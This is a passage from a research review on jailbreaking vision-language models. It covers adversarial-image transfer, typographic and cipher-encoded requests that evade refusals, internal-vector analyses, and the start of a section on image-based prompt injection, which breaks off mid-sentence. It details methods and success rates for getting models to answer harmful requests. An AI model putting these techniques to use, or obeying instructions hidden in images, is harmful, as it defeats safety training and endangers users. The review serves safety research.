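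Qi and colleagues' claim that the attacks consistently increase toxicity is true only of the images they selected. Seven of the 16 images transferred to or from LLaVA produced less toxic text than an ordinary picture. All eight images transferred between MiniGPT-4 and InstructBLIP raised toxicity, though one raised it by only 2.4 points. Those two models are unusually similar, with the same vision encoder, connectors built on BLIP-2's Q-Former, and different versions of Vicuna-13B as backbones.

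### A search across more than 40 models

*Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models* (Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues, 2024), a much larger study of over 40 open VLMs, found almost no transfer. Most of the models came from Prismatic, a suite whose models differ in vision encoder, backbone and training data, so the effects of these differences on transfer can be compared. The researchers built 18 further models with newer backbones such as Llama 3.

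They optimised the images much as Qi and colleagues had, but instead of insults they used harmful requests paired with compliant answers. When they attacked several models at once, they added up the models' losses. They then tested each image on requests they had not used in the optimisation. Claude 3 Opus judged how harmful each answer was and how much it would help someone with a harmful aim, so gibberish didn't count as a successful jailbreak.

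The researchers first attacked 30 models one at a time. The image always jailbroke the model it was optimised on, in fewer than 500 steps, whether or not the backbone had been through safety training. But none of the images worked on any other model. This was true even when the two models shared a vision encoder or a backbone, and regardless of the starting picture or the set of requests used.

Optimising one image against several models at once is a standard way to improve transfer, since an image that has to work on all of them might exploit a weakness that other models share. Schaeffer and colleagues tried this with three groups of eight VLMs. Each image jailbroke all eight models in its group and none outside it. Oddly, jailbreaking eight models took about as many optimisation steps as jailbreaking one.

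Schaeffer and colleagues suggest that this is because an image has so many adjustable values (786,432 in the 512-by-512 images they used). A system of equations with far more unknowns than equations usually has many solutions, and adding seven equations hardly changes that. Similarly, the optimisation may have found an image that exploits a separate quirk of each model instead of a weakness they share. But this can't be the whole explanation, because adversarial images for classifiers also have very many adjustable values and often transfer.

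The researchers don't claim that transferable image jailbreaks are impossible. They lacked the computing power to try more sophisticated attacks, and say that a different way of optimising the images might have changed the results.

### Transfer between close relatives

Schaeffer and colleagues next looked for cases where transfer should be easier. They took four VLMs that started with the same encoder, Vicuna backbone and random connector weights. The first was trained on LLaVA-1.5's instruction data, and the other three on that data plus one or two further datasets. Claude 3 Opus scored the models' answers for how harmful and helpful they were. With an image optimised on the first model, that model scored about 87.5%, and the other three rose from about 15% to between 40% and 60%.

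Further training on the same data also weakened the attack. The researchers optimised an image on a model that had gone through its training data once, then tested it on later checkpoints of the same model. By the third pass through the data, the score had fallen to about 40%, not far above the roughly 30% without an attack.

Transfer was strongest when the researchers optimised images against several models very similar to the target at once. They took nine VLMs that differed in only one detail of training, optimised images on up to eight of them together, and tested the images on the remaining one. For most targets, success rose with the number of models used and came close to the maximum with eight. Closed models rarely have public counterparts this similar, but a company that offers a lightly fine-tuned open model may be vulnerable to this kind of attack.

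The method failed completely on one of the nine models. Its developers had trained it in two stages, first the connector alone, with the backbone frozen, and then both together. In the other eight models, both parts were trained together from the start. All nine began with identical weights, so the extra stage mainly meant that joint training started from a different connector. Schaeffer and colleagues infer that the way image features enter the backbone is critical for transfer. A single two-stage model is weak evidence for this, but later experiments support it.

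### Toxic text and useful answers

Qi and colleagues counted toxic continuations, while Schaeffer and colleagues required answers that were both harmful and useful, so their transfer results don't really conflict. MiniGPT-4 and InstructBLIP may also be similar enough for some images to transfer between them, as with the related models above.

Loose measures of success can make images appear to transfer when they don't. Niu and colleagues (2024) reported that images optimised on versions of MiniGPT-4 jailbroke LLaVA, InstructBLIP and two other models. Schaeffer and colleagues point out that the report gives no answer rates without the attack and counts any reply that doesn't begin with a refusal phrase as a success, including nonsense. The reported rate for LLaVA, about 25%, is roughly what Schaeffer and colleagues' own models reached without an attack. They also took the request from Niu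 and colleagues' example of successful transfer and sent it to LLaVA without an image, and LLaVA wrote almost the same answer.

### The connector as an obstacle

Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) propose a more specific explanation in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*. They argue that attacks on an input that models share, such as text, can transfer, but attacks on a model's internal vectors usually can't, because each model arranges its vectors differently. They count image attacks as the second kind, because an image reaches the backbone as vectors from that model's own connector.

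They illustrate this with two simple models that always give the same output. The first turns an input $x$ into a vector $\phi(x)$ of $H$ numbers and computes $w\cdot\phi(x)$. The second uses the vector $Q^{-1}\phi(x)$, where $Q$ is a rotation, and has weights $Q^{T}w$ that exactly compensate for it. Any change to $x$ affects both outputs equally, so an attack on the input transfers perfectly. But suppose the attacker adds a vector $\delta$ directly to the internal vector. The first output changes by $w\cdot\delta$ and the second by $w\cdot(Q\delta)$. For a given length of $\delta$, the strongest attack on the first model points in the direction of $w$, and the share of its effect that carries over is

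$$R=\frac{w\cdot(Qw)}{\|w\|^2}$$

This is the cosine of the angle between $w$ and $Qw$. If $Q$ is a random rotation, $R$ is as likely to be negative as positive, and its average size is about $\sqrt{2/(\pi H)}$. For vectors of 4,096 numbers, that is a little over 1%.

The calculation explains why images fail to transfer only if connectors in real models turn the same picture into unrelated vectors. Two VLMs also receive the same pixels, so by the same reasoning, an adversarial image would transfer perfectly if they computed the same function of image and text.

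Gupta and colleagues ran 100 pictures through several VLMs and compared the vectors at three points. Just after the connector, no two models had similar vectors. By the last layer, models with the same kind of backbone had similar ones again. The researchers then left out the encoder and connector and directly optimised the vectors that enter the backbone. These vectors jailbroke other models, which is fairly direct evidence that the connector blocks transfer. Outsiders can't use this method on closed assistants, which accept pictures but not vectors.

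Text optimised to jailbreak some of these VLMs often worked on others. Gupta and colleagues used GCG to optimise each suffix on two Prismatic models, then tested it on 14 others, without any image. Success rates ranged from 0 to 100%, and were often high on models with the same kind of backbone. So the failure of images to transfer doesn't mean that Prismatic models are hard to jailbreak.

The same pattern appears in language models without image input. Gupta and colleagues optimised soft prompts of 80 vectors and found that they almost never worked on a separately developed model. They did work across 13 versions of one Llama 3 model that the researchers had fine-tuned in different ways. The internal vectors of those versions had an average cosine similarity above 0.9, compared with less than 0.05 for unrelated models. This fits Schaeffer and colleagues' finding that images transfer only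 between closely related models, though the soft prompt results varied widely between runs.

Gupta and colleagues studied only VLMs with a separate connector. Rando and colleagues had also found no transfer between Chameleon models, which turn images into discrete tokens, but nobody has shown that the cause is the same. Some researchers think the internal vectors of different models become more alike as models grow. If that is also true of image vectors, this obstacle to transfer could shrink.

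### A claim that one surrogate is enough

Cui, Li and colleagues report in *Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models* (ICLR 2026) that an image optimised on a single open model can jailbreak many others. Their attack, UltraBreak, restricts the kinds of pattern the image can contain and aims for the meaning of a compliant answer instead of its exact words. Both constraints are meant to keep the optimisation from relying on peculiarities of the model it was optimised on.

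An image optimised on Qwen2-VL-7B was tested on five other open VLMs, with a language model trained to recognise harmful answers as the judge. Averaged over the five, the share of AdvBench requests that the models answered rose from 6.0% to 52.2%. On two other sets of harmful requests, it rose from 40.6% to 71.1% and from 35.1% to 58.5%.

The attack also changes the text to tell the model to begin its answer with a set phrase. Zong and colleagues' tests on LLaVA showed that such wording can jailbreak a model without any image. Cui and colleagues therefore tested the changed text alone on four of the five models. The table gives the percentage of AdvBench requests answered.

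| Model | No attack | Changed text only | Changed text and image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-VL-Chat | 1.9 | 10.4 | 71.9 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.0 | 0.4 | 35.8 |
| GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking | 2.1 | 2.1 | 30.0 |
| LLaVA-1.6 | 21.4 | 91.2 | 92.9 |

The text accounts for nearly all of the effect on LLaVA-1.6 and very little of it on the other three models, so the image does seem to transfer to those. Attaching any image might weaken refusals, so a further control would have been to send the changed text with an ordinary picture. The closest test used an image that the researchers optimised without restricting its patterns. With this image, Qwen2.5-VL answered 2.3% of AdvBench requests and GLM answered 9.4%, far fewer than with the full attack. On another set of requests, however, the image raised GLM's answer rate from 7.6% with the text alone to 47.6%, compared with 66.0% for the full attack. Much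 of the full attack's increase on that set may therefore have had little to do with UltraBreak's distinctive features.

The unrestricted image also transferred poorly, much as Schaeffer and colleagues would have predicted. It got answers to 63.3% of AdvBench requests from the surrogate but to few from Qwen2.5-VL and GLM. An older attack, which optimises an image and a text suffix together, got answers to 70.0% of the requests from the surrogate but an average of only 5.2% from the other five models, slightly less than with no attack. So the earlier negative result holds for newer models when images are optimised in ordinary ways, but UltraBreak is evidence that a better method can produce images that transfer, at least between open models of modest size.

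The evidence on commercial models is much weaker. The main test used GPT-4.1-nano, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Claude 3 Haiku, which are all small or older models. It also left out the most harmful requests.

| Model | No attack (%) | UltraBreak (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-nano | 26.0 | 38.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 28.0 | 42.0 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 6.0 | 16.0 |
| GPT-5 | 24.0 | 26.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 30.0 | 20.0 |

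The percentages are consistent with a sample of about 50 requests per model. If so, the attack got only five to seven more answers from each of the first three models. Cui and colleagues did not test the changed text alone on these models, so it could explain some or all of the increase. In a separate test on two 2025 models, the attack got perhaps one more answer from GPT-5 and about five fewer from Claude Sonnet 4.5.

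Cui and colleagues attribute this failure to the difference in size between the surrogate and the targets. In their tests on open models, transfer improved with a larger surrogate and declined with a larger target, which supports their view. But GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 probably also had more thorough refusal training than Qwen2-VL, and the experiment can't separate the effect of that training from the effect of size. Independent researchers don't appear to have replicated UltraBreak yet.

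*Mosaic* (2026) describes another jailbreak of closed VLMs, using images optimised on several open models. In each round, the attack also rewrites the request, submits the result to the closed model and keeps the combination that a judge rates as most harmful. We therefore can't infer from its success how well the image would have transferred without the rewritten text and repeated attempts.

### Images that change what a model sees

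Optimised images transfer to current closed models when the attacker only wants the model to misidentify what is in the picture. The attacker makes small changes to one picture, such as a panda, until several open vision encoders represent it much like a target picture, such as a dog. *Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026) counts the attack as a success if the closed model's response reflects the target picture, even if the response breaks no rule.

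*Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026) tested such an attack on three GPT-5.6 models, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash, with 1,000 pairs of pictures for each. The average success rate was 66.7%, compared with about 45% for the best earlier method. *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (2026) includes examples from the ordinary browser versions of assistants from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. All three described an altered picture of a panda as a dog, and mentioned elephants when describing an altered picture of a pizza. The researchers chose these examples as illustrations, so they don't show how often the attack works.

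The attacker doesn't need any feedback from the closed model while computing the image. *One Attack to Fool Them All* (2026), for example, uses only open models for the optimisation. The attacker also doesn't always need to compute separate changes for each picture. *Universal Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs via Target-View Routed Meta Optimization* (2026) computes a single pattern that pushes many different pictures towards the same target, and reports gains of 23.7% on GPT-4o and 19.9% on Gemini 2.0 over the best earlier universal method.

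These attacks probably transfer because different models must all learn to recognise the same things in pictures. Any encoder that is useful for describing photographs must represent dogs differently from pandas, and the connector must preserve that difference for the VLM to describe photographs well. A change that makes a panda look like a dog to several open encoders therefore has a good chance of doing the same in a closed model. But nothing in training ensures that the same meaningless patterns of pixels make a refusal less likely in different models.

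## Why are requests refused in text answered when shown in a picture?

In 2023, open VLMs that refused a typed request often answered it when it was written on a sheet of paper and photographed. Anyone can do this because the method is black-box, whereas computing an adversarial image takes gradients. The method works only if the model reads the picture correctly, while adversarial images rely on pixel patterns that mean nothing to a person.

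### Refusals that cover only text

The usual explanation is that developers use text to teach models to refuse, and these refusals don't fully extend to images with the same meaning. For example, the developer of the crossword app trained its model not to give away solutions by rewarding it for refusing thousands of typed requests. If a user photographs a handwritten note asking for seven across, the model can read it because the connector learned to pass on the contents of pictures well enough for the backbone to describe them. But nothing in the connector's training ensured that the note would also trigger a refusal.

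A simplified formula shows how this could happen. Suppose $h$ is the vector that the backbone has computed by the end of the request, $r$ is a direction that refusal training has made it sensitive to, and $b$ is a threshold:

$$P(\text{refusal})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r\cdot h-b)}}$$

Suppose, using invented numbers, that $b=2$. If the typed request gives $r\cdot h=5$, the model refuses 95% of the time. If the photographed note gives $r\cdot h=1$, it refuses only 27%, even though the rest of $h$ may identify the clue equally well in both cases. Real refusals are more complicated, but research on text-only models has found that a single direction accounts for much of their refusal behaviour.

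A picture can play different roles in a harmful request. A typographic image contains the harmful words. A picture that only accompanies the request adds nothing essential, because the typed text already states all of it. In other cases, the text and picture are harmful only in combination. For example, a photograph of a paddling pool is harmless, and so is a request for tips on diving in head first, but someone who followed those tips in that pool could be badly hurt.

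The explanation above fits typographic images best. It can't fully explain attacks that add a picture to a harmful text request, since refusal training should cover the harmful words in the text. When the harm emerges only from the combination of text and picture, the model may never have learned a refusal that could carry over.

### Harmful words in a picture

In *FigStep*, Gong, Ran and colleagues (2023) put the harmful words in a plain black-on-white picture and left only a harmless instruction in the text, telling the model to complete what the picture had begun. They had GPT-4 write 500 questions on ten topics that OpenAI's and Meta's usage policies restrict, and tried each question five times on each of six open VLMs. They judged the replies by hand and counted a question as answered if any of the five replies gave the requested information. The table gives the percentage of questions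 answered.

| VLM | Backbone | Typed question | Typographic image |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | Vicuna-v1.5-7B | 57.4 | 84.0 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | Vicuna-v1.5-13B | 45.4 | 88.2 |
| MiniGPT-4 | Llama-2-7B-Chat | 23.8 | 82.6 |
| MiniGPT-4 | Vicuna-7B | 50.6 | 68.0 |
| MiniGPT-4 | Vicuna-13B | 83.4 | 85.2 |
| CogVLM | Vicuna-v1.5-7B | 8.2 | 87.0 |
| Average | | 44.8 | 82.5 |

Including CogVLM inflates the average gap. Its rate for typed questions is low because it handles text without an image poorly and often replied that the (non-existent) image contained no such information, not because it refuses well. Without CogVLM, the averages are 52.1% for typed questions and 81.6% for questions shown in a picture.

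The most informative result is for MiniGPT-4 with Llama-2-7B-Chat. Its developers trained only the connector, so the backbone kept the original chat model's weights, and training on images can't have eroded its fairly strong refusals. On the seven topics with clear harm, such as malware and fraud, the model answered 5.1% of typed questions and 76.9% of those shown in pictures. This comparison is close to a control experiment. InstructBLIP couldn't provide one because its Vicuna backbone is weaker.

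But the typed questions and the pictures also differed in wording, so Gong and colleagues gave three of the models all the words of the attack as text, without a picture, on a smaller set of 50 questions. MiniGPT-4 with the Llama-2 backbone answered 30% of them, compared with 90% when the harmful words were in the picture. LLaVA-1.5-13B answered 60% as text and 92% with the picture. The wording therefore explains part of the difference, especially on LLaVA, but moving the same words into a picture makes both models much more likely to answer.

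Putting a harmful question in a picture isn't always enough to get past a model's refusals. When Gong and colleagues wrote the plain question into a picture and asked for an answer, MiniGPT-4 answered 26% of the questions and LLaVA answered none. They think a direct question triggers refusals more easily than an unfinished text does. LLaVA's very incoherent replies suggest that it may also have failed to read the question.

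### Pictures that accompany or complete a request

*MM-SafetyBench* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) is a larger test with 1,680 questions on 13 topics. The researchers moved the key phrase of each question into a picture and had the remaining text refer to the picture. Each question came with three pictures, making 5,040 question-picture pairs. One picture was a scene from an image generator, another showed the phrase as written words, and the third combined the two. The researchers tested 12 VLMs, including InstructBLIP, with GPT-4 as the judge.

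On average across topics, LLaVA-1.5-7B answered 41.0% of requests given in text alone and 71.5% when the picture contained written words. But five of the topics concern politics, government decisions or legal, financial and medical advice, and the model answered most of those questions even in text alone. Averaging the published results for these five topics separately from the rest shows the attack's effect more clearly.

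| Input to LLaVA-1.5-7B | All 13 topics | Eight topics with clearer harm | Five topics on politics and advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text alone | 41.0 | 11.4 | 88.4 |
| Generated scene | 45.4 | 16.1 | 92.2 |
| Written words | 71.5 | 55.2 | 97.6 |
| Scene and written words | 72.1 | 55.6 | 98.6 |

On the eight topics where refusals mostly worked, written words in the picture made the model about five times as likely to answer. A generated scene that was supposed to convey the same phrase had much less effect, possibly because the model didn't recognise what the scene was meant to show. Liu, Zhu and colleagues found many replies in which a model described or misread the picture and so gave a safe answer by accident. IDEFICS, for example, had a low attack success rate mainly because its replies had little to do with the questions.

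MM-SafetyBench is no longer a hard test for a well-defended model. Recent defences cut the success rate of its attacks to almost zero, according to *Evolving Contextual Safety in Multi-Modal Large Language Models via Inference-Time Self-Reflective Memory* (2026).

In a smaller experiment, Liu, Zhu and colleagues gave LLaVA-1.5 the full text of 300 harmful requests, once with a related photograph from the web and once with an unrelated one. With unrelated photographs, the model answered only 5.1% of requests about illegal activity and 2.3% of those involving hate speech. It answered far more with related ones. They suggest that a related picture makes the visual side of the model dominate, and that this side has had no refusal training.

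Liu, Shang and colleagues (2024) got a rather different result in *Unraveling and Mitigating Safety Alignment Degradation of Vision-Language Models*. They used VLSafe, a set of 1,110 harmful requests that come with harmless photographs and make sense without them. They then removed the photographs or replaced them with blank images, and had a language model judge whether each reply was unsafe.

| Input | LLaVA-1.5-7B | LLaVA-1.5-13B | ShareGPT4V |
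|---|---|---|---|
| Request with photograph | 61.5 | 31.8 | 57.1 |
| Request with blank image | 56.9 | 38.5 | 52.4 |
| Request with written caption | 5.5 | 1.3 | 5.3 |
| Request alone | 1.9 | 0.7 | 4.1 |

Adding even a blank image removed more than half of LLaVA-7B's refusals. The model's weights and the request stayed the same, so the image must have caused the difference. The image's content hardly mattered, and describing a photograph in words had only a small effect.

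It's not clear why unrelated photographs did so little harm in one study when blank images did so much in the other, since both tested LLaVA-1.5. The studies used different requests and judges, and an image would more easily get a model to answer requests that it only just refuses without one. Liu, Shang and colleagues tested a third set, 330 jailbreak prompts that people had shared online, and found a smaller gap for LLaVA-7B, which gave unsafe replies 21.5% of the time with a photograph and 12.7% without one. So an accompanying picture can weaken refusals a great deal, but how much depends heavily on the request.

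Ren and colleagues tested four open VLMs on FigStep's typographic images and on SIUO ("safe inputs but unsafe output"), a benchmark for harm that emerges when safe inputs are combined. The table shows the percentage of requests that each model tried to fulfil completely.

| Model | Typographic image | Harm from combination |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 48 | 52 |
| Qwen 2.5 VL | 60 | 81 |
| InternVL 2.5 | 22 | 83 |
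| Llama 3.2 Vision | 4 | 3 |

In the same study, Qwen and InternVL refused nearly all typed harmful requests but answered about four in five SIUO requests. Llama's low figures are misleading because 84% of its replies to typographic images and 89% of its replies to SIUO missed the point of the request. It often replied that it couldn't identify people, whatever the picture showed.

SIUO is weaker evidence than FigStep that models respond differently to pictures and text. Ren and colleagues call some of its examples borderline, such as a picture of yarn with a question about a suitable present for a mother, which supposedly reinforces gender roles. Many people would want a model to answer that question. A model could also miss the danger of diving into a paddling pool when the user describes the pool in words. Researchers would need to compare responses to the picture and text versions to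 show that pictures are the problem.

### The same content in text and in pictures

Azulay and colleagues compared how six recent models responded to the same harmful requests when they were hidden in text and in pictures, using three kinds of encoding.

A cipher gives the model the request in a made-up code, along with the key. The code uses nonsense words in the text version and symbols in the picture version. Stand-ins replace the harmful thing with something harmless, and the model has to infer from context what the harmless thing stands for. In text, the context is the surrounding sentences. The pictures show either a scene with a substituted object or a piece of writing, such as a book cover, with a substituted word. Riddles require the model to solve analogies to find out what the request is about.

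The researchers started from 159 requests in HarmBench, a standard collection, and gave each up to five tries. Three language models decided by majority vote whether each reply complied. The table shows the percentage of requests with at least one compliant reply.

| Model | Cipher, text | Cipher, picture | Stand-ins, text | Stand-in objects, picture | Stand-in words, picture | Riddles, text | Riddles, picture |
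|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 10.7 | 40.9 | 8.1 | 4.1 | 12.9 | 39.6 | 13.8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 5.7 | 8.2 | 16.9 | 11.5 | 14.4 | 24.5 | 13.2 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 89.3 | 97.5 | 58.8 | 52.0 | 32.8 | 67.9 | 52.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 15.1 | 14.5 | 19.0 | 45.6 | 48.6 | not reported | 6.3 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 86.8 | 86.2 | 29.5 | 35.6 | 51.5 | 51.6 | 29.6 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 84.9 | 87.4 | 39.0 | 41.1 | 58.1 | 62.3 | 38.4 |

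Claude Haiku 4.5 shows the clearest gap between pictures and text. It complied with 65 of the 159 requests when the cipher used symbols, compared with 17 when it used nonsense words. Nearly half of this difference comes from cybercrime, where it complied with 24 of 33 requests in pictures and two in text. There was no difference for misinformation. GPT-5.2's increase from 5.7% to 8.2% is only four more requests, which could easily be chance.

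The other encodings produce a different pattern. Gemini 3.1 Pro showed no gap between text and pictures with the cipher, but with stand-ins, both kinds of picture worked more than twice as often as text. On Gemini 3 Flash, text with stand-ins worked better than either kind of picture. Riddles worked better as text than as pictures on all five models with reported results for both.

Across all comparisons, pictures did better in 11 cases and text in 12. With only one try per request, pictures did better in 10. These data support only the conclusion that some models, but not others, refuse less when certain encodings arrive as pictures, although Azulay and colleagues describe the gap as systematic and broadly reproducible. The example in their abstract, Claude Haiku with the cipher, has the largest gap in favour of pictures in the table.

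The text and picture versions of the encodings also don't match perfectly. A scene and a sentence can give different hints about what a stand-in means. An image generator drew the picture riddles from text descriptions, so some clues were probably lost. The two versions of the cipher match most closely, because the key gives the model the same information in both.

### Refusing and failing to understand

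A model that can't decode a riddle can't comply with it, so a lower success rate with pictures doesn't necessarily mean the model is better at refusing. Azulay and colleagues counted refusals and misunderstandings separately for each encoding. The table gives percentages of all replies, not of requests. The last column gives refusals as a percentage of the replies that weren't misunderstandings.

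| Model and encoding | Refused | Misunderstood | Complied at least partly | Refusals among the rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5, cipher in text | 95.2 | 0.6 | 4.2 | 96 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, cipher in pictures | 45.8 | 37.2 | 17.0 | 73 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B, cipher in text | 33.0 | 2.0 | 65.0 | 34 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B, cipher in pictures | 20.3 | 12.8 | 66.9 | 23 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, riddles in text | 37.9 | 37.1 | 25.0 | 60 |
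| Claude Haiku 4.5, riddles in pictures | 25.8 | 67.8 | 6.4 | 80 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B, riddles in text | 27.1 | 38.1 | 34.8 | 44 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B, riddles in pictures | 12.4 | 70.4 | 17.2 | 42 |

Both models refused the cipher less often in pictures than in text. Qwen3-VL-32B's refusal rate fell from 33.0% to 20.3%, but its success rates in the earlier table are almost equal because it also misunderstood more requests in pictures. The gap in refusals may therefore be more common than the success rates suggest.

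Total refusals also fell when riddles were shown as pictures, but mainly because the models understood fewer of the riddles. Among the replies that weren't misunderstandings, Claude refused more often with pictures than with text, and Qwen3-VL-235B refused about equally often with both. These refusal rates are only a rough guide, because a model can refuse a suspicious-looking message without decoding it, and the picture riddles it does solve may be the more obvious ones.

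Azulay and colleagues expect picture attacks to become more effective as models get better at interpreting images. The older results are consistent with this. Liu, Zhu and colleagues found that LLaVA answered 77.3% of a reduced set of their questions, while a version built on a smaller backbone answered 66.7%. They attribute the difference to LLaVA's better ability to follow instructions. But a more capable model could also be better at recognising the harm, and Gemini 3.1 Pro complied with the picture cipher far less often than Gemini 3 Flash.

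### What happens to the internal vectors

A picture can get past a refusal only if its meaning reaches the backbone but whatever normally triggers the refusal does not. Several groups have looked for signs of this inside the models.

Ren and colleagues examined the visual tokens of a typographic image in LLaVA-1.5. They replaced each token $v$ with the vocabulary word whose embedding $E_w$ points in the most similar direction:

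$$\text{word}(v)=\underset{w}{\arg\max}\;\cos(v,E_w)$$

LLaVA couldn't accurately report the text in the picture, but the words nearest to the visual tokens included "illegal", "method" and "organ", which match the picture's contents. The harmful meaning therefore seems to reach the backbone even if the model can't spell out the words. However, the nearest word may still be quite far from the visual token. The analysis also changes nothing in the model, so it can't show whether the model uses these words or what causes a harmful answer.

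Gong and colleagues compared the final-layer vectors of harmful and harmless questions. In LLaVA and MiniGPT-4, the two formed separate groups when the questions were typed but overlapped when they were shown as typographic images. This would be expected if the models distinguish harmful questions from harmless ones less well when reading them from a picture. But the comparison shows only a correlation, and it relies on t-SNE, which plots high-dimensional vectors in two dimensions and can distort the distances between them. In CogVLM, the groups overlapped even for typed questions.

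Liu, Shang and colleagues went further and changed the vectors. They first found that the vectors for requests with an image, even a blank one, lie in a different region from those for text alone. The backbone learned its refusals on text, so they suspected that this shift takes the model out of the region where refusals work. They then tried to reverse it. If $h_o$ is a vector for the request with its photograph, $h_c$ one for the request with a meaningless image, and $h_t$ one for the request alone, the corrected vector is

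$$h^*=h_o+\alpha\,(h_t-h_c)$$

where $\alpha$ sets the strength of the correction. The difference $h_t-h_c$ is meant to undo the effect of having any image at all, while leaving in what this particular photograph shows. They applied the correction to the last token in every layer.

Applying a separate correction for each request reduced LLaVA-7B's rate of unsafe replies on VLSafe from 61.5% to 3.2%, close to the 1.9% for the request alone. The model's accuracy on science questions dropped by only about two points. When $\alpha$ was as high as 2, the correction was too large and damaged the model's general abilities.

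This is a causal test, since the researchers changed the vectors and refusals returned. It shows that the model retains an ability to refuse that an image prevents it from using. It is weaker evidence that the shift caused by images suppresses refusals, because $h_t$ comes from a request that the model nearly always refuses, so the correction may simply add the refusal back. If the attached image is the same meaningless one used for the correction, $h_o$ equals $h_c$, and with $\alpha=1$ the corrected vector is exactly $h_t$. The model would then refuse for the same reason as it does without an image.

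A version that uses one direction per layer for all requests partly avoids this problem, and it reduced unsafe replies to 5.4%. A direction computed from VLSafe also reduced unsafe replies to the jailbreak prompts from the web, from 21.5% to 6.1%. But VLSafe consists of harmful requests, so even this direction could contain a general push towards refusing. Computing it from harmless requests alone would be a better test. The researchers also measured usefulness only on ordinary questions about science and photographs, which wouldn't reveal whether the corrected model refuses harmless requests that sound alarming.

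Azulay and colleagues looked at stand-ins in Qwen3-VL. In the 32-billion-parameter model, they computed a refusal direction by subtracting the average vector for harmless requests from that for harmful ones:

$$r=\bar h_{\text{harmful}}-\bar h_{\text{harmless}}$$

They then measured how closely the model's vectors at the end of a prompt pointed in this direction. In the late layers, the match was strongest for harmful text, moderate for pictures of harmful objects, and much weaker when a harmless object replaced the harmful one. This resembles the falling value of $r\cdot h$ in the formula at the start.

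To see whether the harmful meaning was still there, they used the logit lens on the smaller Qwen3-VL-8B. This technique takes the vector $h_l$ from a middle layer $l$ and applies the final step of the network to it straight away, which gives a rough idea of the word that the model is leaning towards at that point:

$$p_l=\text{softmax}(W h_l+c)$$

Here $W$ and $c$ are the weights that normally turn the last layer's vector into word probabilities. The researchers asked the model to name the object in one word. With the altered pictures, words for the dangerous object scored high in the later layers, although the pictures no longer showed it. The harmless word's score recovered only in the last layer. Azulay and colleagues suggest that the dangerous meaning emerges in the model too late for the mechanism that triggers refusals to act on it.

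They call these findings preliminary, and both are correlations. The two measurements come from models of different sizes and from different prompts, so nobody has yet shown both a weak refusal signal and a recovered dangerous meaning in the same reply. A causal test would add the refusal direction back during an attack and check whether the model refuses. Another test would compare successful attempts with failed ones. If the proposed explanation is right, the refusal signal should be weaker in the successful ones.

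### Are pictures special or just unfamiliar?

Perhaps refusals fail on any unusual encoding, including pictures. Gong and colleagues cite earlier work in which ciphers and translations into rarely used languages jailbroke text-only models. Azulay and colleagues' text results also give this explanation considerable support. Li, Zhang and colleagues found that Qwen3-VL-32B refused 97.8% of plain harmful text requests, but Azulay and colleagues' text cipher got it to comply with 84.9% of requests within five tries. The two studies used different requests and ways of counting, but that can hardly explain such a large difference. For this model, hiding the request matters far more than whether the code uses words or symbols.

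Internal measurements also fit this explanation. In Qwen3-VL-32B, stand-ins in text weakened the refusal signal much as stand-ins in pictures did. If the same effect occurs without a picture, visual tokens can't explain it.

Other results are hard to explain without something specific to images. Adding a blank image, which encodes nothing, made LLaVA answer many requests that it otherwise refused. MiniGPT-4 answered 30% of questions when the whole attack was in text and 90% when the harmful words were in a picture, though those words were in plain English both times. Claude Haiku resisted the cipher well in text but not in the picture version.

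Gong and colleagues also tried a text cipher and a translation attack on MiniGPT-4 with the Llama-2 backbone, using 150 questions that it had refused in plain text. Neither got answers to more than 6% of the questions on any of three topics, whereas FigStep got answers to between 38% and 86%. This seems to support an explanation based on images, but the model, a small one from 2023, may not have understood the ciphers and translations.

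The two explanations are compatible. Refusals seem to work best on inputs that resemble those in refusal training, and a picture can differ from those inputs both because it is an image and because it encodes the request in an unusual way. For LLaVA and MiniGPT-4, which learned to refuse from text alone, using an image was often enough to avoid a refusal. Newer models vary, probably because their developers have put different amounts of effort into covering images in refusal training. This would also explain why older typographic attacks now work poorly on some models while new encodings still succeed.

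Models that reason step by step before answering may be better at noticing a hidden request, but also at piecing it together. Yan, Sun and colleagues (2026) report in *Red-teaming the Multimodal Reasoning* that attacks built around such reasoning succeed on many current VLMs. Shi, Lyu and colleagues (2026) find in *MME-Safety* that comparing the reasoning with the final answer matters for judging safety. Video could spread a harmful meaning over many frames, none of which looks harmful alone, but Azulay and colleagues have left that to future work.

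## What can an image supplied by a third party do?

Prompt injection, unlike a jailbreak, uses a third party's image to attack the user. The image might come from a web page, an e-mail, a screenshot or a street sign. Refusal training gives little protection against this, because the attacker often wants something that assistants routinely do, such as sending an e-mail or recommending a product.

Images suit this attack because a model may read things in a picture that a person overlooks or can't see. Software that scans incoming text for suspicious instructions also misses those in an image, because they exist only as pixels. People also pass pictures on, and Bagdasaryan, Hsieh and colleagues (2023) point out in *Abusing Images and Sounds for Indirect Instruction Injection in Multi-Modal LLMs* that even a chatbot without internet access is exposed, because its user may show it a picture from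 a website or a job applicant's CV.

### Control through altered pixels

Bagdasaryan and colleagues first tried writing the instruction into the image, but this failed on both models they tested, LLaVA-7B and PandaGPT-7B. They also tried to make the encoder represent the image as it would the instruction's text, but its representations of images and text are too far apart. They then used the model's gradients to compute an image that made the model give a reply they had chosen.

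In what they call dialog poisoning, the chosen reply is itself an instruction. The image makes the model announce, for example, that it will talk like a pirate from now on. If the user's questions are $q_1$ and $q_2$ and this announcement is $w$, the model writes its second reply from

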